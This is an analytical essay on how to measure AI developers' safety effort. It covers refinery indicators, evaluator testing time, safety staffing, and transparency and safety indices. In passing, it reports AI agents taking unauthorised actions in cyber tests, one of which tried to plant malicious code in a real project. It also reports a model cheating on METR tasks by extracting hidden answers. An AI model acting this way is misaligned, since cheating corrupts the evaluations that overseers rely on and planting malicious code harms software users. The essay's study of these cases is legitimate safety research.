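On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Sixteen minutes later the refinery exploded. The disaster killed 15 people, injured another 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

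Before the explosion, the refinery had an excellent injury rate, the measure BP watched most closely. The rate was a third of the industry average, as Hopkins notes, and improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce a bonus. Three people died at the site that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths.

BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Most workplace injuries come from falls, trips and vehicle accidents, and a company can prevent many of these without inspecting its pipes. The regulator also relied on injury rates. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) quotes the investigators' finding that a national focus on sites with high injury rates had reduced attention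 to rare catastrophes.

BP had more relevant figures. The Baker panel published the refinery's counts of overdue safety inspections and of leaks, which engineers call losses of containment.

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections, total | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| – pressure safety valves | 1,191 | 565 | 263 |
| – pressure vessels | not given | 548 | 696 |
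| – tanks | 58 | 9 | 342 |
| – pipe-thickness points | not given | 519 | 487 |

Leaks rose by 52% in two years. The total inspection backlog fell between 2002 and 2003, but BP gave no separate figures for vessels or pipe thickness in 2002, so the two totals may not cover the same things. Between 2003 and 2004, when the categories were the same, the total rose by 9%. The backlog for safety valves alone fell by more than half.

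Comparing refineries was even harder. Some counted each overdue pipe system once, while others counted every point where inspectors should have measured the pipe's thickness. The Whiting refinery used both methods in 2004, and counted 881 overdue inspections with the first and 60,030 with the second. The Cherry Point refinery reported almost none, but the panel's consultants found several vessels and many pipes overdue for inspection there.

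Texas City shows that a company can have a very low injury rate while its control of major hazards is getting worse. It is weaker evidence than the hospital studies, because investigators examined it after a disaster and knew what to look for. We also cannot infer from it how often refineries with rising leaks explode.

### Pairing the indicators

The panel partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators, which record failures after they happen. Hopkins thinks this was the wrong diagnosis. Injury rates misled BP because they measured the wrong hazard. Leaks are lagging indicators too, and they were a clear warning. The panel itself recommended that BP adopt a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and injuries from process accidents, which is also a lagging indicator.

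HSE's "dual assurance" method is meant to prevent this kind of mistake by linking every indicator to a particular hazard. A company first decides what could go wrong and which controls should prevent it. For each control, HSE advises the company to define what success looks like and set a lagging indicator. The company then identifies the routine work the control depends on and sets leading indicators, including how far each may worsen before managers must act. An AI developer could treat a filter against weapons requests the same way. The lagging indicator might be the number of dangerous answers that get past the filter in real use, and the leading indicator might be the share of scheduled filter tests that staff complete on time.

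If the two indicators for a control disagree, managers know to investigate that control. HSE developed the method with the chemical industry, based on companies' experience and practical judgement rather than on statistical comparisons like those of hospitals.

Hopkins prefers to count failures in use. When these are too rare to give a rate, a company should move back along the chain of events only until it finds something frequent enough to count. The right measure therefore depends on scale. An industry may have enough deaths to calculate a yearly rate, while a single site has to count injuries or leaks. In Hopkins's example, Chinese coal mines were killing more than 10,000 miners a year. If the mines carried out more safety audits but the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

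Failure counts are also harder to manipulate without lying. A manager who has to train more people can shorten the course in good conscience, but can't honestly hide an equipment failure. The counts still depend on how someone defines a failure. The panel's definition of a fire included a burning scaffold board and a short circuit in a switch, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin.

### What carries over to AI

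AI developers could easily repeat BP's mistake. A company might greatly reduce its model's offensive or inaccurate replies, which are common and easy to count, without making it harder to use the model to build a weapon. The closest equivalent of a refinery leak is a safeguard that fails in real use, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Developers of popular models have enough users to calculate how often safeguards fail, at least for the failures they detect.

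Process scores in AI may also indicate unmeasured quality, as they do in hospitals. A company that publishes a thorough system card may be careful in other ways too, at least until laws or rankings start to reward the card itself.

AI safety also lacks other features of these older fields. Clinical trials had shown that the measured heart drugs save lives, so a fall in their use was a bad sign even before anyone counted deaths. Nobody has comparable evidence that two more weeks of testing prevent a given amount of harm from AI. Refinery engineers also know that leaks come before explosions, whereas the warning signs of an AI catastrophe are still largely guesswork. And technology changes more slowly in hospitals and refineries than in AI, where a link that researchers established between a process measure and an outcome on last year's models may not hold for this year's.

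The number of companies is also very small. To detect a correlation as weak as the one for heart attacks, researchers would need about 130 AI developers. With the twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, they could rule out chance only if the correlation were above about 0.58.

However, process measures might predict outcomes better in AI than in hospitals. Hospitals mostly follow the same guidelines, while AI developers differ widely in how much they test and whether they have a safety framework. AI researchers can also run experiments that would be impossible with patients, such as attacking the same model thousands of times with and without a safeguard. These experiments can show how much a safeguard improves test results, but not how much harm it prevents.

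## Insider accounts and release records: testing time and staffing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) adds that all eight were OpenAI staff or outside testers, and that they said they would normally have had "several months" for testing.

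The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, got six months of testing, while o3, which OpenAI was about to release, got days. The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless".

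The sources also complained about which models OpenAI was testing. The company had promised to test for dangerous misuse by training its models further on specialist data, to find out how much they could help someone make, say, a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before development is complete. A former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice.

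OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In these accounts, OpenAI defended its testing as adequate but did not deny that the tests had become shorter.

The testimony on timing is fairly strong, even though it is anonymous, because testers know their own deadlines and are unlikely to confuse a few days with several months. They are less reliable on why managers chose a particular release date, and on whether testing as a whole became less thorough, since each sees only part of it. People who are happy with their deadlines have little reason to contact a journalist, so eight complaints don't show how common the problem was. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the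 same eight people.

### How long outside evaluators have had

Several developers let outside organisations test their models before release, and some of the resulting documents give dates. The blogger miclchen had an AI model collect these dates for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, then spot-checked and corrected the list. The table below adds Claude Sonnet 4 and some later releases.

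The evaluators include METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. SecureBio works on biological risks. The government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Documented time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
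| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various red-teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred) |
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About 1 week of work |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work |
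| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | AISI, Apollo | 1 week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | AISI / CAISI | 8 days / 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | AISI / CAISI | 3 working days / 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | METR | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By Sept 2026 | AISI | None, reportedly |
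| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sept 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

GPT-4 is missing because OpenAI never said how long its outside testers had access. It began recruiting them in August 2022, about seven months before the release. The "six months" in the Financial Times may therefore refer to a whole testing programme and "days" to one tester's access, in which case part of the apparent cut comes from the difference in what was measured. METR's time with o3 was also longer than "days" suggests, although other testers may have had less.

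METR's record is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. It had about a week each with o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 days with o1-mini, and later two to three weeks each with o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days, about twice as long as it had spent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these figures measure how long METR had access and others how long it spent working, but they do not show a continuing decline. If testing time at OpenAI fell sharply, most of the drop probably happened before September 2024.

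AISI's time with Anthropic's models, by contrast, has fallen. It had about a week each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, then three working days for Opus 4.6. In September 2026, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from either company.

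It is unclear why Anthropic excluded AISI from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. Only selected US organisations can use the model, but Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that the same was true of Mythos 5, which AISI did test. A few weeks before the release, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. The exclusion could therefore reflect caution about the tests, a hurry to release, or politics. It reduced outside scrutiny while Anthropic could still have changed the model's safeguards before launch.

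The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, says that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. GPT-5 came closest to this standard among the models released since then. METR received it on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release on 7 August, but sent preliminary results after 17 business days, and it is unclear whether METR still had access after that. The testing period for Opus 5.5 was half the recommended minimum.

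Testing for less than 20 days does not automatically breach the code, which says "most" rather than "all". According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers can also skip outside evaluation if a model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The table may be unrepresentative, because many developers and evaluators don't disclose how long testing took.

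### What evaluators can do in one to three weeks

Evaluators who have one to three weeks to test a model can often find only the obvious problems, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run public benchmarks, try known jailbreaks and get a rough idea of what it can do. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build the software it needs to perform at its best, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. As a result, they may miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they had no time to check a surprising result.

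Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. This would still appear as an outside evaluation in a table that recorded only whether Apollo had access.

Giving evaluators more time also has drawbacks. Developers need staff to supervise them, and the release may be delayed. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model can change so much during 20 business days that the evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets.

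Evaluators need three things: time, access to the model's internal workings, and information about how the developer built and tested it. A count of testing days does not capture improvements in the other two, such as those between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-4.5, METR tested only an earlier checkpoint. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without the usual safeguards.

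Even with this access, METR could not reliably estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

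To solve this problem, METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, not another week with the same tasks. Anthropic has had similar difficulties with its own tests. By February 2026, its models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Evaluators can build better tests between releases, so the access period understates the total work behind an evaluation.

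METR has also begun to examine companies outside the release cycle. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model reports made with developers in 2025 and two in 2026, along with two broader risk assessments in 2026. A count of model reports alone would fall by two-thirds, even though METR may be learning more about each company than before.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Competition clearly limited public scrutiny in this case, although METR itself saw the evidence and could share its main conclusions freely.

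Developers usually review signed reports, a weakness that anonymous testimony does not have. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Are days the right unit?

OpenAI defends shorter tests partly by pointing to automation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. If testers had the same help, and an agent's workday were worth a person's, they would get through about four times as much each day.

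That would not make up for a twelvefold cut in testing time, from six months to 15 days. Testers would complete about a third of the original work. The agents available in April 2025, when OpenAI gave its reply, were also much weaker. The actual speedup depends on the task, since software can run a fixed set of questions very quickly but may be little help in judging a strange answer. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

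Another defence is that testing can start on earlier versions, so the time between the final version and the release understates the total testing time. This is reasonable if testers repeat the important tests on the final version. Otherwise, the developer has to assume that later training did not add a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's statement that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models could be true, but outsiders would need test results from both versions to check it.

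Releases have also become smaller and more frequent, and a small change may need less testing. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on its earlier work on GPT-5 and judged the new model a low-risk, incremental improvement. Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

But a developer that tests each model only against the one before could approve a long series of small changes without anyone examining what they add up to. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. Seven months later, its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was four times as long, although METR doesn't consider that figure robust.

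Frequent releases also make the EU's recommended period harder to meet. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 between 16 April and 22 September 2026, an average of 53 days apart (Maier, 2026, *Both Columns, One Vendor*). Four weeks of outside testing for each model would have taken up more than half of the average gap. Two weeks for each would have totalled eight weeks, which is fairer to compare with GPT-4's six months than two weeks is. However, METR's list of reports includes only the last of these four models.

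A better measure than days would combine the hours experts spent, the computing power they used and the share of important tests they repeated on the final model. Six people working full-time for two weeks put in 480 hours, while two people working full-time for five weeks put in 400, yet the second evaluation would rank far higher if measured in days. Developers and evaluators could publish these figures without revealing trade secrets.

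Such figures would still measure effort rather than the danger that extra testing uncovers. To link the two, researchers could set different deadlines in a kind of study that already exists, where one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another tries to detect it. If teams with one week found as many of the hidden objectives as teams with four, the cut in testing time would be much less worrying.

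### Safety staff

Reliable public figures on safety staff are harder to find than testing dates. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that companies track the number and seniority of their AI researchers on each team. Personnel departments already have most of this information, but Chan and colleagues say it still needs to be compiled and presented. Outsiders can estimate some of it from sites such as LinkedIn.

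Without such figures, people tend to rely on departures. The best-known case is from May 2024, when Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* treated the Financial Times report as apparent confirmation of his complaint. OpenAI also dissolved the Superalignment team, which Leike had co-led, less than a year after creating it and moved the remaining members to other groups.

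Closing a team is stronger evidence than a resignation, because it is the company's decision. But it shows a loss of capacity only if the work stopped or shrank, and the former members may have continued it elsewhere in the company. Leike went on to lead alignment work at Anthropic, so OpenAI lost his expertise to a competitor.

More resignations followed in autumn 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

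These resignations are evidence of what well-informed people believe. Both men spoke under their own names and left their jobs, which makes their statements more credible than anonymous complaints, but people can resign because they disagree about the future even if current safety work hasn't been cut. Whether capacity fell depends on whether the companies replaced them, how quickly, and with people of similar experience. Losing the person who writes the safety reports could matter a lot, but only for a few months.

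Total safety headcount can also mislead. Suppose a company's safety staff grows from 40 to 60 while its total research staff grows from 400 to 900. It has 50% more people working on safety, but their share of research staff has fallen from 10% to 6.7%. Headcount is the better guide to how much safety work gets done, but the share better reflects the company's priorities. If the other researchers are also producing new models faster, each safety employee has more to check.

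Automation makes these numbers harder to interpret, since a smaller team with good tools may do more than a larger one did before. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, using software that sorts their on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, running experiments and reviewing the work of AI systems. Companies would report the average share of time spent on each category. Employees may object to the surveillance, and the software can't distinguish careful review from a quick glance.

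Chan and colleagues propose an outcome measure to deal with that last problem. Companies would randomly sample AI-generated code and analysis, and record how many samples contained defects, how serious the defects were, and whether reviewers caught them before use. If a company had fewer reviewers but they missed the same share of serious defects, better tools would be a plausible explanation. If that share rose as reviewers left, the company would have evidence that it had lost capacity it needed.

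## Scored documents: transparency and safety indices

Outsiders can rarely find out how many people a company employs on safety, but they can read what it publishes. An index scores these documents, along with other public evidence, against a list of questions. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has published four editions of the AI Safety Index. The average score fell in the latest edition of each.

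### How documents become a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which a company discloses enough. The indicators range from the sources of a model's training data to the company's enforcement of its usage rules. Under "risks evaluation", for example, a company earns the point if it tests the model's risks before release and publishes the results at release.

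The researchers asked 23 companies to report on every indicator, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched websites, model cards and regulatory filings, and had an AI agent do the same search. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. Two researchers then scored each company independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

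Finally, each company saw its provisional score and could dispute it or supply more information. This step raised the average score by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Some of the gain is real, because companies made more information public in the process. But this step also makes a score depend partly on how much staff time a company is willing to devote to the index.

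### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the latest drop as a deterioration, while Stanford University (2025) reported it with the caveat that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

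Some indicators became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for, so a company that published the same text in both years could lose the point. Other changes helped companies, which now had to name only their five largest data sources of each type and could get credit for explaining that a supplier held a missing figure. Wan and colleagues do not estimate the net effect.

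The set of companies also changed. Nine appeared in both 2024 and 2025, and six of these were in the 2023 edition as well.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
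| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average for these nine fell by 6 points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the overall fall, almost two-thirds of it, came from changes in which companies the index covered. Five companies that had averaged just over 60 in 2024 left the index. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Even the 6-point fall partly reflects reduced cooperation from companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. All nine companies in the table wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to write the first drafts for Anthropic and Mistral. Reports first drafted by the researchers scored about half as much as the others, mainly because companies can disclose information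 that outsiders can't find. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by less than 2 points.

However, that small average fall combines large gains at IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, with large losses at OpenAI and Meta. Five of the nine companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. These five lost 11 points on average. This is the most relevant figure for a race among frontier developers, although the stricter questions probably account for some of the loss.

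The high score in 2024 was also partly due to method. The researchers asked companies for reports for the first time that year, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. From 2023 to 2025, the six companies included in all three editions gained an average of 7 points. Meta and OpenAI went from being the most open of the six to the least open.

### The unchanged indicators

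A fairer test would compare the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators alone. Wan and colleagues examined how companies' answers had changed but gave examples rather than a score. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta stopped disclosing the number of chips it used, though it still disclosed the type. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse and when the company warned or banned users, but its card for o3 included much less about enforcement.

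These examples show that some companies withheld kinds of information they had previously disclosed, and changes in the scoring cannot explain this. The examples do not show how common it was. A score based on nine indicators would also be crude, because a single changed answer would move a company's score by 11 percentage points.

Researchers could instead rescore the 2024 documents using the 2025 indicators. The comparison would be imperfect, since companies had no reason in 2024 to answer questions that were first asked in 2025. But it would work for information that companies publish anyway, such as system cards and usage policies, and AI agents have made searching for it less work.

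Companies' own explanations suggest that competition encourages secrecy. On 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected "competitive advantages". Google said that figures on computing power could give competitors an idea of its methods. But these secrets mostly concern how companies build models, which is the subject of 34 of the 100 indicators. Only ten cover a model's risks and the safeguards against them, and another ten cover monitoring after release and accountability, so a company could lose 30 points without withdrawing anything it had published about safety.

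IBM's near-perfect score of 95 is therefore weak evidence about safety at the frontier. On the ten indicators for risks and safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored seven and Google scored three, but Google's overall score was higher than OpenAI's.

Scores ranged from 14 to 95, and Wan and colleagues conclude from this that openness depends more on each company's priorities than on industry-wide pressure. That counts against a general race to the bottom. But the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, whose customers have more use for the information. The Frontier Model Forum members all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to stand out. If so, they may be keeping one another's standards mediocre without lowering them.

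### Grades for safety practices

The other index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers safety more directly. For the summer edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across domains.

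The indicators here are much more stable, since 35 of the 37 also appeared in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
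| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | – |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped a grade because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed a boundary, while Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11 and its grade stayed the same. A change of 0.03 could easily be chance. If five experts graded a domain, one of them lowering OpenAI from a B to a C would be enough to cause it. The index therefore gives no real evidence that the three leading companies became better or worse overall.

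The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss this way, but missing information may explain part of xAI's. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey. The institute acknowledges that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice, and it assumes that companies' official statements are true. Overall participation held steady at five companies, the same number that *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported for the winter edition.

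The experts' expectations may have risen as well. Their grading scales use absolute standards, but by June 2026 the experts were judging companies whose models could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. An expert could reasonably think that a testing programme good enough for last year's models now deserves a lower grade, even if the company is doing as much as before.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral, a French company, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. These are good reasons to be cautious about the level of the grades. They matter less for the trend, because a panel's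 strictness would not explain a fall in grades if it was the same in both editions. The panel's membership changed little, although one expert joined.

Overall scores can also hide changes that offset each other. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a B for risk assessment. Both grades fell to C+ in the summer, while the companies' grades for current harms rose.

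### Fuller frameworks, weaker promises

The grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, even though the company dropped its commitment to pause in the same period. Meta's framework grade rose from D+ to C−, although the institute says Meta also weakened its pledge to pause.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. It also found that all of them except xAI had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The framework grade covers how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for them. A more detailed framework can score better on most of these criteria even if the company has removed its most demanding promise.

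Some of the weaker promises now depend on competitors. According to the experts, Anthropic had committed to pausing even if it did so alone, but now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One expert thought that the same principle applied to every developer, and that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". In its own summary, the institute is more cautious and says that only some companies cite competitors.

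Clauses saying that a company may require less of itself if its rivals do are rare direct evidence that competition is a cause of declining safety. Most process measures, such as testing time, show that something changed but not why. In these clauses, the company itself gives the reason in advance, in a dated document. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model also take fewer precautions when their rivals do.

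This evidence is limited because a clause only permits a company to lower its requirements, and the company might never use it. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a developer invoked the clause, named the rival and released a model with weaker safeguards. A company may also prefer blaming its rivals to admitting that a promise had become expensive or had never been practical. Anthropic's earlier policies already had an exception for races against careless rivals, so the new wording partly makes that exception more prominent.

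The effect of these clauses depends on which competitors can trigger them. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no published safety framework. If their conduct is enough to trigger a clause, other developers may already be free to relax their requirements. If a clause applies only when a rival has an equally capable model, it may not be triggered for years. Conditional clauses also let a fall in standards spread in a way that unconditional promises do not. If every developer may match its least careful rival, one developer's decision to cut its safeguards can release all the others from their obligations.

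Companies have also made conditional offers to do more. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each offer would take effect only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. These offers are more useful than no promise, because governments can learn from them what an agreement would need to contain. They are also further evidence about cause, since each company is saying that its rivals prevent it from slowing down.

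### When system cards appear

The timing of system cards became controversial in 2025. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Wan and colleagues add that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Of the 13 companies they scored, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their main model's risks before release and published the results at release.

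These cases show poor practice in 2025, but showing a decline would require similar records from earlier years. The count also depends on definitions. Counting only full releases of frontier models would exclude GPT-4.1 and the experimental version of Gemini, two of the cases that caused the most concern.

California's SB 53 began to reduce this freedom when it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. As enacted, it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a powerful model that was trained efficiently could be exempt. The Future of Life Institute also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, among the state laws in force or due to take effect.

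The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Wan and colleagues note that it requires them to publish little else. The accompanying code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing the information they document. Officials and auditors may therefore receive the best new evidence about safety effort, which an index based on public documents will not include.

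Publishing a model card now seems routine at the largest American developers. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website for comparing these documents, covers recent models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including nine OpenAI models from o3 to Astra. As more developers publish on time, timing becomes less useful for telling them apart, just as aspirin rates are of little use for comparing hospitals when nearly all of them give aspirin.

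The public release date may be the wrong deadline for a system card, because employees often use a model before customers do. OpenAI told the institute that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A system card published by the public release date can therefore come too late to inform decisions about risks inside the company.

### Counting pages and documents

Longer documents do not necessarily contain more information, so word counts can overstate a company's openness. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers to the transparency index had grown longer over time, even though scores fell in 2025. One reason was that the researchers had asked for complete answers instead of links to other documents. Another was that companies had started to acknowledge or explain what they would not disclose, as Amazon did for 33 indicators and Google for 30.

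The number of documents depends on how often a company releases models. Suppose a company publishes one 200-page system card in its first year and four 100-page cards in its second. The total number of pages has doubled and the number per model has halved, but neither figure shows whether the company tested its models more thoroughly. The later cards might be shorter because the models differed only slightly from earlier ones, or because the company skipped some tests.

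Published test results may be impossible to check. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much a model had memorised.

Companies also learn what earns points. In 2025 the researchers gave them a sample answer for each indicator for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM followed the sample's format. This made IBM's answers easier to compare, and many contained real figures. But a company could use the same format to get a respectable score while disclosing very little.

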